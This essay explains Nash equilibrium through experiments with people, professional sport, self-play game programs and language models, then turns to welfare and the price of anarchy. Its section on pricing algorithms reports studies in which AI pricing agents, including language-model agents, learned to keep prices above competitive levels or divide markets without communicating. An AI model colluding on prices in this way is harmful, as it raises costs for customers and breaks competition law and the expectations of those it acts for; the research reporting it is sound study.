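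Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, compared prisoner's dilemmas played once with repeated ones to test two explanations of cooperation, reputation-building and altruism. A selfish player may cooperate to build a reputation, but only if they will face the same opponent again. Altruism can explain cooperation in a single round, but does not by itself explain why people would cooperate more when the game is repeated. People cooperated in both settings, and more in the repeated one, so neither explanation was enough alone.

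The defence becomes untestable if the theorist infers utilities from the same choices the theory is supposed to predict. If cooperating always shows that a person values cooperation, and defecting always shows that they don't, no observation could count against equilibrium. To avoid this, a researcher can estimate people's concern for fairness in one set of games and use the same estimates to predict what they do in others. If each new game requires new values of *α* and *β*, the theory can't predict how people will play it.

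### Markets, penalty kicks and serves

The best evidence for equilibrium comes from people who know their game well. In the 1950s the economist Vernon Smith began giving students private values and costs for an imaginary good and letting them trade by calling out offers. Over a few trading periods, prices moved close to the level at which supply equals demand. Holt and Roth note that Smith got efficient results from small groups who knew nothing of each other's values or costs. Economists had thought that such prices required very many well-informed traders.

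A price that balances supply and demand need not be a Nash equilibrium of the trading game, so Smith's results support Nash's theory only indirectly. Plott and Williamson's *Markets for Contracts* connected market prices to Nash equilibrium more directly by combining a market with a game. Prices converged to a competitive equilibrium that was consistent with the Nash equilibrium of the game.

Professional sport offers a test of mixed strategies. A penalty kicker and a goalkeeper each choose a side at almost the same moment, and whatever helps one hurts the other. In equilibrium, the kicker must be equally likely to score on either side. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta published an analysis of 1,417 penalties from professional matches. These are the percentages that went in, where a kicker's natural side is the easier one for their kicking foot:

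| | Keeper dives to natural side | Keeper dives to other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to natural side** | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| **Kick to other side** | 95.0 | 58.3 |

The equilibrium for this table predicts that kickers will choose their natural side 61.5 per cent of the time and that keepers will dive there 58.0 per cent of the time. The actual figures were 60.0 and 57.7 per cent. Kickers scored on close to 80 per cent of their attempts on each side.

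For the whole sample, a standard test would detect a gap in scoring rates of about 4 percentage points, so this is strong evidence about the average. The evidence about individuals is much weaker. Palacios-Huerta also tested 42 players with at least 30 penalties each, and the results for most of them were consistent with equal scoring rates. But for a kicker with 30 penalties, the test would probably miss a gap smaller than about 30 percentage points.

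In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves to the left and right in ten major tennis matches, to test whether servers won equally often on both sides, as equilibrium predicts. The server's winning rates differed significantly in only one of 40 comparisons, no more than chance would produce. But their samples were small, and they would usually have missed a gap of less than about 20 percentage points. They also found that servers switched sides too often for their choices to be random, so a receiver could in principle have predicted them slightly better than equilibrium allows. In 2023 Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders reported on nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Winning rates were very close to the theory for men and somewhat less close for women, and closer for higher-ranked players than for lower-ranked ones.

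### When equilibrium predicts well

Professional players practise one game for years, see the result of every choice, and face opponents who will punish any habit they fall into. These conditions explain much of the difference between them and students who meet a new game every few minutes. Practice at one game may not help much with another, though. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that Spanish footballers stayed close to equilibrium in an unfamiliar card game, but in 2010 Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found that other professionals did not.

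Experience also helps only if learning leads towards the equilibrium. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, had people play two versions of rock-paper-scissors with an extra action called Dumb. Each version had one equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time. Learning should bring players to the equilibrium in the stable version, and drive them into a cycle like Shapley's, in which nobody uses Dumb, in the unstable version. When the payoffs were high, people chose Dumb less often in the unstable version, but they never abandoned it altogether.

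Higher stakes therefore moved play further from equilibrium in that game. The total amount of money matters less than how much a player loses by departing from the equilibrium while others are still making mistakes. The two versions of the traveller's dilemma differ in the size of that loss.

How well equilibrium predicts behaviour also depends on how many equilibria a game has. *Some Experimental Non-Zero Sum Games with Lack of Information About the Rules* reports an early classroom experiment with Yale seniors, in which the results of six simple games gave some support to equilibrium over other solution concepts. But when a game has several equilibria, even experienced players may settle on a bad one, as most of the students in the minimum-effort experiments did. To predict which equilibrium players will reach, a researcher needs to know about their history or their expectations of each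 other.

Holt and Roth point out that many military, legal and political conflicts happen only once. The people involved therefore have no record of similar choices to learn from. In these conflicts, an equilibrium prediction is most credible if a player would do well to follow it even when the opponent might not, as in the high-penalty traveller's dilemma. If the prediction depends on a long chain of reasoning about what each side thinks the other thinks, most people will probably stop after a step or two, as they do in the number-guessing game.

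## How well equilibrium predicts what AI agents do

People fail to reach equilibrium partly because they stop reasoning after a step or two. A computer can carry the same reasoning much further, so one might expect AI agents to come closer to equilibrium as they become more capable. The evidence for this is fairly good in two-player zero-sum games but weak in other games. It comes from two very different kinds of player: programs that learn a single game by playing it against themselves millions of times, and language models, which learn mainly from text and are usually given a game for the first time in a prompt.

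### Poker

In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and shifts towards the choices that have worked best. In a two-player zero-sum game, suitable no-regret rules bring its average strategy close to equilibrium. No opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average if the players take turns in each seat, so the designers of a two-player poker program can aim for equilibrium without studying any opponent. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues found a strategy for one simple form of two-player poker so close to equilibrium that a human lifetime of play would not be enough to detect the difference. In 2017 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat four leading professionals at a much larger form of the game.

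The guarantee does not hold with three or more players, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone showing tails, because anyone who switches alone loses 2. A program that trains only against copies of itself might settle on heads. If it then plays against two players who have settled on tails, it loses 2 in every round, even though each player's choice belongs to one of the two equilibria.

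Self-play can still work well without the guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus learned six-player poker through self-play, did some further search during play, and beat professionals in 2019. A likely reason is that poker players have few chances to help each other, and most hands soon have only two players left.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy depends much more on cooperation. Seven players each command a European power, write their orders in secret and reveal them together. An attack often needs the support of another player's army, and that support is wasted unless both players write orders for the same move. In the "no-press" version players cannot talk, so they rely on shared habits and on what they can infer from each other's moves.

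*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned no-press Diplomacy entirely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, a single agent trained on human games lost by a wide margin when all the other players were DORA agents, but a single DORA agent did no better than average when all the others were trained on human games. DORA had learned something close to an equilibrium, but one very different from human conventions. Nothing in its training rewarded those conventions, because none of its training partners followed them.

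Later researchers kept self-play but tied it to human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) builds on a method that penalises an agent for straying from a model of human play. If *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose action *a*, and *u*(*a*) is what the action is worth, the agent chooses *a* with a probability proportional to

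*τ*(*a*) exp[*u*(*a*)/*λ*].

The agent imitates people when *λ* is large and chooses best replies when it is small. Suppose people choose a familiar move 90 per cent of the time and an unfamiliar one 10 per cent of the time, and the unfamiliar move is worth 1 more than the familiar one. The agent chooses the unfamiliar move 23 per cent of the time if *λ* is 1, and 86 per cent if *λ* is 0.25. Earlier work had found that this method predicts human moves at least as well as pure imitation and plays much better. Two agents trained in a similar way ranked first and third by rating in a tournament with 62 human participants. Cicero, a related system that also negotiated in English, ranked in the top 10 per cent of players in an online league later in 2022. Both systems needed data about how people play, which isn't contained in the rules and payoffs of Diplomacy.

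### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play 144 games with two actions per player, for ten rounds each. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after the opponent defected once, it never cooperated again, even if the opponent cooperated in every later round.

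In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the equilibrium is to defect throughout, but GPT-4 doesn't seem to have chosen its moves by equilibrium reasoning. It cooperated at first, and it did not change its behaviour in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round. It also became more forgiving when told that the other player might make mistakes.

In another of their games, players score only if they choose the same option, which gives 10 points to the player who prefers it and 7 to the other. People often alternate between the two options. Against a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, which scores 50 points over ten rounds, while following the alternation scores 85. From the fifth round GPT-4 could predict the program's next move correctly, but it didn't use the prediction when choosing. When the prompt asked it to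 predict before each choice, it began to alternate. Equilibrium requires correct expectations and best replies to them, but without that prompt GPT-4 did not choose the best reply even when it could predict the program's move.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, the match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending, depending on the tournament. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least one half, which was true in the first two tournaments but not in the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85, 77 and 2 per cent of its moves in the three tournaments, and GPT-4o mini in 88, 87 and 96 per cent.

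In the third tournament, Gemini's cooperation collapsed, as equilibrium predicts, but GPT-4o mini's rose. After each phase, strategies with higher scores gained copies at the expense of the others, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the first two are very weak tests of the prediction because equilibrium allows both cooperation and defection in them.

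*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison of more recent models, covering 25 models and 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds with a known end, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models did not consistently defect more, as they should have if capability brought equilibrium play. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its cheaper Haiku models about 40 per cent. Google's rate rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6,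 two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Mini, also found that results depended most on which company had made the model.

These figures don't show that the cooperative models played badly. The nine strongest models in Affonso's study faced only fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, defecting throughout earns 14 points, cooperating throughout earns 30, and cooperating until a final defection earns 32. An agent that recognises such an opponent should therefore cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, even though the equilibrium strategy is to defect in every round.

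The last round is a cleaner test, because defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Both were among the most capable models in the study, so capability alone does not explain the difference. The estimates for individual models are rough, since the strongest models played each combination of game and opponent only once. Affonso also reports 51,906 trials in total, but the two parts of the study add up to nearly 58,000.

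### New games and mixed strategies

The best evidence that capability helps comes from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026). *GENSTRAT* generated new two-player zero-sum card games, so that no model could have memorised the solutions, and computed exact equilibria for 27 of them. Five frontier models broke even against the equilibrium strategy, while the three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a best reply to the equilibrium strategy in 99.1 per cent of its decisions. The hardest games were mostly too large to solve, so the result may not extend to them.

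Breaking even against an equilibrium strategy is easier than playing one. In the coin-matching game, someone who always shows heads breaks even against an opponent who shows heads half the time, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the models seldom randomise and that the strongest one almost always gives the same answer in the same position. If a model's other moves stayed at equilibrium, an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the strongest models and 0.13 from the weakest. An opponent who could exploit every habit at once might gain more.

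Joshua Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) directly tested whether language models randomise, using the coin game from Goeree and Holt's experiments. In equilibrium, a large prize for one match does not change how often Row chooses Top. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models, all smaller or cheaper than the companies' flagships. With the large prize and time to reason, every model chose Top in at least 95 per cent of its replies as Row, compared with 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's students. The models' written reasoning often contained the correct equilibrium mix, followed by an argument for choosing one action anyway. In one reply, the conclusion that equilibrium meant flipping a coin was followed by "But since I have to pick one".

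In a single game this is not an error, since each action in the mix is a best reply, but an opponent who can learn the pattern can exploit it. Foster also found that models could not randomise on request. Most of those that reasoned, when told to take one option with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, took the more likely option every time. A random number generator fixed this almost completely, but in the coin game the models had to decide whether to use it. Haiku and Luna usually did, and an opponent could make no statistically clear profit against them. Gemma 4, one of the open models, used it in 98 per cent of decisions when the prizes were equal and in 7 per cent when one prize was larger.

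Affonso reports that models approximate the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies. This may not contradict Foster, because an even split over many trials can come from a model that always chooses by position. When the prizes were equal in Foster, Gemma 4 chose the first action listed in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Its choices split evenly only because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts. Affonso randomised the order, so some of the apparent mixing it reports may have the same cause.

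A game outside the zero-sum class shows a different kind of departure. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests four open models on games that include this one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 7, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 8 | 9, 3 |

Column does better by choosing Left whatever Row does, so the only equilibrium is Top and Left, although both players would do better with Bottom and Right. On a scale where 0 is equilibrium play, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.96, the 32-billion model 0.90, the 70-billion model 1.02 and the 72-billion model 0.32. All three larger models were closer to equilibrium than the smallest in this game, but in two other games the 70-billion model was further from it than the 8-billion one.

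### Algorithms that set prices

Pricing software raises the same question in a market. Many experiments use Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*, such as the prices both firms charged last time. After earning a profit *π* and reaching situation *s*′, it updates the estimate to

(1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)],

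where the maximum runs over all prices *b*, *α* sets the speed of learning and *δ* is the discount factor. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that pairs of pricing programs learned to charge well above the competitive price without communicating. Their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists this among several similar results, including Timo Klein's in 2021, and notes that the stability of high prices depends on timing and on what the firms can observe.

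High prices can be an equilibrium if firms expect retaliation. In the earlier example of two firms that each hold output down to 3, a firm can raise its immediate profit by cheating. But if cheating leads both firms to produce the Nash output of 4 in every later period, a firm earns more over time by not cheating, as long as *δ* is at least 0.53. Calvano and colleagues looked for this pattern by forcing one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, which usually made the first cut unprofitable, and both prices then rose back over several periods.

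However, high prices can also arise without the threat of retaliation. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied programs that gave no weight to future profits, so later punishment could not deter them from cutting prices. Programs that learned only from the prices they charged could still settle close to the monopoly price, while those that also worked out what other prices would have earned reached the competitive price. The high prices resulted from a failure to learn, because either firm could have immediately earned more by charging less.

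So we can't tell from the price level alone whether the programs are in equilibrium, and the answer can differ between algorithms. The same is true of language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless changes to the prompt greatly affected how far above. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. That fits a repeated-game equilibrium, but an agent may be avoiding a price war that its rival would never start. A direct test would hold one agent's strategy fixed and search for the most profitable reply to it. If that reply earns clearly more than the other agent's strategy does, the two are not in equilibrium.

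*Institutional AI* also describes an experiment with several products in which firms run by language models divided the markets between them, again without communicating directly. This division, too, is an equilibrium only if no firm would gain by entering a rival's market.

### What a model has read and how the game is worded

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about game theory, so a model that makes the equilibrium choice in a famous game may be repeating an answer from its training data. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o recognised a repeated prisoner's dilemma from its description and always cooperated in the first round. When the experimenters flipped the payoffs, it defected in the first round 70 per cent of the time if it answered directly, but only 35 per cent if it wrote out its reasoning, in which it often treated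 the game as the standard prisoner's dilemma.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses a new payoff table at every training step, which makes memorised answers less useful. The success rate was 83 per cent on games with three actions per player, even when padding made the prompt as long as one for a twelve-action game. On actual twelve-action games it was 7 per cent, so the difficulty came from the size of the game rather than the length of the prompt.

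Training on game theory can contaminate a test of a model, but it also makes the model more like the players in Nash's argument. Nash assumed players who could deduce the theory's prediction and use it, and a model that knows the theory fits that assumption better than most students do. But it lacks a reason to think that its opponent knows the theory and will act on it.

The story around the payoffs can also affect a model's choice. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) gave GPT-4 a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between friends. GPT-4's stated reason to cooperate was that there would be no later chance to repair the friendship, although standard theory treats the lack of a future as a reason to defect. If changing the story changes the choice, either the model isn't responding to the payoffs in the table or the story has changed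 its preferences.

### Copies of the same model

Two copies of a model given similar prompts will often make the same choice, whereas a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies assumes that players randomise independently. Copies can therefore cooperate with each other at high rates for a reason that would not apply to any other opponent, as in Hofstadter's argument. Copies also share weaknesses, so an opponent who learns one agent's habits may be able to use them against every agent built on the same model, as Foster points out.

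A thousand replies from one model give a precise estimate of how that model behaves under the prompts used, but they are not statistically equivalent to a sample of a thousand different players.

### What the agent wants

Writing "you earn 5" in a prompt does not give a model a utility of 5. Foster's prompts described dollar earnings, but he paid nothing and did not tell the models to maximise them. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise total score, and Shadarevian and colleagues told theirs to maximise expected chips. Defection is easier to predict when the prompt gives the model a goal like these, though habits from training may still affect its choices.

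Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models cooperate in the last round because training has made them value cooperation in itself, but concedes that they may simply not apply backward induction. The models' choices are consistent with both explanations. If they do value cooperation in itself, their utilities differ from the payoffs in the table and mutual cooperation may be an equilibrium, whereas failing to apply backward induction would be a mistake.

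The solution, as with people, is to estimate a model's concerns in some games and use them to predict its behaviour in others. Affonso's results are mixed evidence on whether this would work. Affonso reports that models' cooperation rates are unrelated to how much they demand in bargaining, which counts against a general concern for the other player, but also that Anthropic's models demand less than OpenAI's newest ones.

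Self-play systems largely avoid this problem, because their designers choose the reward and can check how well the system earns it. An agent acting for a customer may respond to the customer's instructions, the developer's training and the wording of the task, and an outside observer may know none of these well enough to write down the game.

### Evidence that capability brings equilibrium play

A convincing test would use new games and give several generations of models the same prompts. The payoffs would come from a reward the models had been trained on, or from preferences estimated in other games. Each agent would play against copies of itself and agents from other developers. The researchers would measure how much a player could gain by switching to a best reply to each agent's actual strategy, because breaking even against an equilibrium opponent is too easy a test. If greater capability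 leads to equilibrium play, that gain should shrink towards zero as models improve, including in games that are not zero-sum.

Games are most informative when equilibrium and simpler rules predict different choices, as in the coin game with the large prize. In the low-penalty traveller's dilemma, a capable agent that expects human opponents should claim far more than the equilibrium amount, so the agent should be tested against opponents it has good reason to think are as capable as itself. If strong agents still make high claims against each other and earn more by doing so, greater capability will have moved their play away from equilibrium.

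## What an equilibrium shows about how good an outcome is

When players reach an equilibrium, the outcome is good in some respects. Each player has chosen as well as they could, given what the others did, so nobody wants to change what they are doing. People can also plan around the outcome because it lasts, and nobody has to enforce it.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player gets at least the payoff their maximin strategy guarantees, because otherwise they would gain by switching to that strategy. But this minimum can be low. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, which is what each player gets when both defect.

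### What markets achieve

The most influential argument for trusting equilibrium is the first welfare theorem of economics. According to this theorem, competitive markets are Pareto-efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, each person buys the goods they like best among those they can afford, at prices where supply equals demand.

The proof is short if people only trade goods they already own. Suppose someone could redistribute the goods people hold after trading so that at least one person was better off and nobody was worse off. Anyone who preferred their new goods could not have afforded them at market prices, or they would have bought them already. Nobody's new goods could cost less than their old ones either, because that person could have bought the new goods, which are at least as good, and had money left over for a little more. So the new goods would cost more in total than the old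 ones. But they are the same goods and must cost the same, so no such redistribution can exist.

This argument assumes that traders take prices as given, which is plausible only if none of them is big enough to move a price. It also assumes that people always want a little more of something, and that there is a market for everything they care about, so that a factory has to pay the people who breathe its smoke. Even then, the theorem shows only that the outcome is efficient, and an efficient outcome can be unfair. For example, if one person owns everything at the start, leaving it all with them is efficient.

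When some markets are missing, for example when farmers can't insure against drought, the outcome is usually inefficient. *Generic inefficiency of stock market equilibrium* (Geanakoplos et al., 1990) explains that Pareto efficiency is judged against a planner who can allocate resources more freely than traders can in the existing markets.

### Why the theorem does not extend to games

In most games, a player's own payoff does not reflect how their choices affect others. Someone who defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2, even though this lowers the other player's payoff by 3. In *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (working paper 1983, journal article 1986), Dubey proved that this kind of inefficiency is normal in games where payoffs vary smoothly with the players' strategies. An equilibrium in these games is Pareto-inefficient unless at least one player is at an extreme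 point of their range of strategies, apart from special cases that arbitrarily small changes in the payoffs would remove.

The two firms that each produce 4 units and earn 16 show why. If one of them cuts its output by 0.1, it loses only 0.01, because 4 units is the peak of its profit curve, where the curve is flat. Its rival gains 0.4. If both cut their output by 0.1, each earns 16.38. In equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action, but players can usually still help each other while losing almost nothing themselves.

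An example in Dubey's paper can be retold as a story about two flatmates. Row controls the heating and Column controls the volume of the music, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Row wants the heating at 0.4 and the music at 0.2, while Column wants 0.8 and 0.6. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual settings and their ideal. In equilibrium, Row sets the heating to 0.4 and Column sets the music to 0.6, and each loses 0.16. If they compromised on 0.6 for the heating and 0.4 for the music, each would lose only 0.08.

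In a game with a finite list of actions, the extreme points are the pure strategies, so the theorem does not apply to equilibria in which at least one player uses a pure strategy. Hunting stag together, for example, is efficient and stays efficient if the payoffs change slightly. The theorem does apply when everyone mixes, as in the third equilibrium of the stag hunt, where each hunter's expected payoff is 3 but could have been 4. In the coin-matching game, which is one of the special cases, the mixed equilibrium is efficient because one player's gain is always the other's loss, but an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can make it inefficient.

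### The same equilibrium in a better game

Being an equilibrium and being a good outcome are independent properties. The bonus of 3 used earlier, paid to each player in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the other defects, made mutual defection better for both than mutual cooperation, though a lone defector still got more. A bonus of 5 makes mutual defection the best outcome in the table for both players:

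| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each player still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

The same thing happens in any game. Let *pᵢ*(*s*) be player *i*'s payoff at the profile *s*, and add to it an amount *bᵢ* that depends only on what the other players do. When player *i* compares two of their own strategies, *bᵢ* appears on both sides and cancels out. Best replies and all equilibria therefore stay the same, however large *bᵢ* is and whether it helps or harms the player.

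*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) calls these amounts the nonstrategic component of a game. It shows that in any finite game with a pure equilibrium, changing this component alone can make the pure equilibria exactly the Pareto-efficient outcomes. In the stag hunt, for example, subtracting 4 from a hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts stag, and 3 whenever the other hunts hare, gives each hunter 0 in both pure equilibria. If the hunters' choices differ, the stag hunter gets −3 and the hare hunter −1. Hunting hare together, which was worse for both than hunting stag together, is now just as good.

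We can just as easily make a pure equilibrium inefficient by fining each player a large sum whenever all the others play their equilibrium strategies. Each player's fine depends only on what the others do, so no best reply changes and the equilibrium remains. Everyone pays the fine in equilibrium, but nobody pays if any two players deviate, so with a large enough fine everyone would be better off if two did. Knowing that an outcome is an equilibrium therefore doesn't tell us whether it is efficient, unless we also know something about the payoffs.

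Observing the players' choices also can't show whether mutual defection is the worst symmetric outcome or the best, because people who maximise their own payoffs will defect in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Similar problems are common outside game theory. For example, a factory owner's decision about their own chimney is little evidence of how much they mind the smoke from next door, so someone has to ask them or measure the smoke to find out.

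### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

When players' payoffs or costs can be added up, we can measure how far an equilibrium falls short of the best possible outcome. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) had in mind internet users sharing an unregulated network when they proposed, in *Worst-case Equilibria*, comparing the worst Nash equilibrium with the best possible outcome. This ratio is now known as the price of anarchy. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst.

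Both ratios need a measure of welfare, usually the players' total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 2 in equilibrium and 6 at best, so both ratios are 1/3. In the stag hunt, the total is 6 in the worst equilibria and 8 in the best, so the price of anarchy is 3/4 and the price of stability is 1. When players minimise costs, the ratios are at least 1 instead of at most 1.

The price of anarchy and the price of stability can be far apart. Suppose ten households choose between a cable that costs 10 and one that costs 2, and the users of each cable split its cost equally. If all ten use the expensive cable, each pays 1. A household that switched alone would pay 2, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for all ten to use the cheap cable, which is the best outcome. The price of anarchy is 5, because the worst equilibrium costs 10 in total and the best outcome costs 2.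 The price of stability is 1, because the best outcome is itself an equilibrium. The price of stability is the better guide if somebody can propose an outcome and the players will accept any proposal from which no player would gain by deviating alone.

Even the best equilibrium can be wasteful. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) gives an example that works like this. Four households can lay private cables for 12, 6, 4 and 3, or share one that costs 13. If all four share, each pays 3.25, so the household that can lay its own cable for 3 leaves. The remaining three would then pay 4.33 each, so the household that can lay its own for 4 leaves too, and this continues until everyone has a private cable. The total cost is then 25 instead of 13. For games of this kind with *k* players, the price of stability (the cost of the best equilibrium divided by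 the lowest possible cost) is never more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, or about 5.2 for a hundred players.

No such limit holds for games in general. In a two-player game from *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024), the players' average payoff is 2 in the better of two equilibria, while another outcome would give them 100 each.

### Roads and traffic

Traffic is the standard example because people can measure delays and add them up. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described a choice between two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers uses it. The second road is never slower than the first, so all the drivers take it and each spends an hour travelling.

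If half the drivers used each road, the first would still take an hour, but the second would take only 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, which is the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. Nobody would be worse off than in equilibrium. But each driver on the first road could save almost half an hour by switching, and has no reason to consider the delay this would cause others.

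The loss can be much larger if the second road slows sharply only when it is nearly full. Suppose it takes *x*¹⁰ hours. In equilibrium, everyone still uses it and takes an hour. If only 79 per cent of drivers used it, they would arrive in about five and a half minutes, and the average for all drivers, including those on the slow road, would be about 17 minutes. The equilibrium time is about 3.5 times that average, and higher powers of *x* make the ratio as large as we like.

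In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make everyone's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, passing through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes *T*/100 minutes, where *T* is the number of drivers on that road, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes *T*/100 minutes, where *T* is again the number of drivers on that road. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

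Now somebody builds a road from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. Even if all 4,000 drivers use the road from Start to A, it takes only 40 minutes, so it is always quicker to reach B through A than directly. From A, it is likewise always quicker to reach End through B. Everybody therefore drives from Start to A to B to End, which takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85 minutes, but every driver would save 15 minutes if the new road closed.

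The new road can shorten the average trip, but only slightly. The average is lowest when 500 drivers take the new road and the rest split evenly between the old routes. It is then 64.7 minutes, about 19 seconds less than without the road.

### Why the loss is limited when delays are linear

In Braess's network, the price of anarchy with the new road is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Roughgarden and Tardos report that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in road networks of any size, if each road's delay has the form *ax* + *b* and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

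The proof compares the load *f* on a road in equilibrium with its load *x* in the best outcome. In equilibrium, no driver can save time by changing route. So if the drivers took their routes from the best outcome while the delays stayed at their equilibrium levels, the total time would not fall. On each road, that total includes (*af* + *b*)*x*. Because (*x* − *f*/2)² is never negative, *fx* is at most *x*² + *f*²/4, and therefore

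(*af* + *b*)*x* ≤ (*ax* + *b*)*x* + ¼*af*².

Adding this up over all the roads shows that the equilibrium total is at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the best total.

Such a bound would be of little use if drivers never reached equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, makes this objection to his own field and answers it for many games. Let *Cᵢ* be player *i*'s cost and *C* the total. A game is smooth if there are numbers *λ* and *μ*, with *μ* below 1, such that for any two profiles *s* and *s\**,

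Σ *Cᵢ*(*s*; *s\*ᵢ*) ≤ *λC*(*s\**) + *μC*(*s*).

On the left, each player switches alone from *s* to their part in *s\**. If *s* is an equilibrium, no player gains from this switch, so *C*(*s*) is at most the left side. Taking *s\** to be the best outcome and rearranging gives a price of anarchy of at most *λ*/(1 − *μ*). For the road networks just described, *λ* is 1 and *μ* is 1/4, so the bound is again 4/3.

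This proof relies on equilibrium only for the fact that no player would do better by switching to their part in the best outcome. No-regret learners meet the same condition on average in the long run, because no single action, played throughout, would have given them a lower average cost. The bound therefore applies to their average cost too, even if their play cycles for ever. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that a little remaining regret weakens the bound only slightly.

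*Learning in Games* (2016) lists several bounds of this kind. If there are few enough drivers that each one noticeably adds to the delay, the bound for linear delays is 2.5 instead of 1.33. For auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the bound is 1.58. The method can also cover players who don't know each other's preferences, but *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) notes that there is no general result when those preferences are correlated, as they might be among bidders for the same oil field.

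### What a worst-case ratio leaves out

A bound of 4/3 covers the worst network and the worst equilibrium, so a particular city may lose far less. It also compares the equilibrium only with the best outcome possible on the same network. If a town's only road takes three hours, the price of anarchy is 1, because no outcome is better than everyone taking that road.

The ratio also depends on where the payoff scale places zero. Adding 100 to both players' payoffs in every cell of the prisoner's dilemma leaves their preferences and best replies unchanged, and mutual defection is just as inefficient as before. But the price of anarchy rises from 1/3 to 202/206, or about 0.98, which makes the outcome look almost fully efficient. Utilities have no natural zero, so neither ratio is the correct one. Roughgarden and Tardos therefore prefer Pareto comparisons when payoffs express only preferences, and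 use ratios for concrete quantities such as money and delay.

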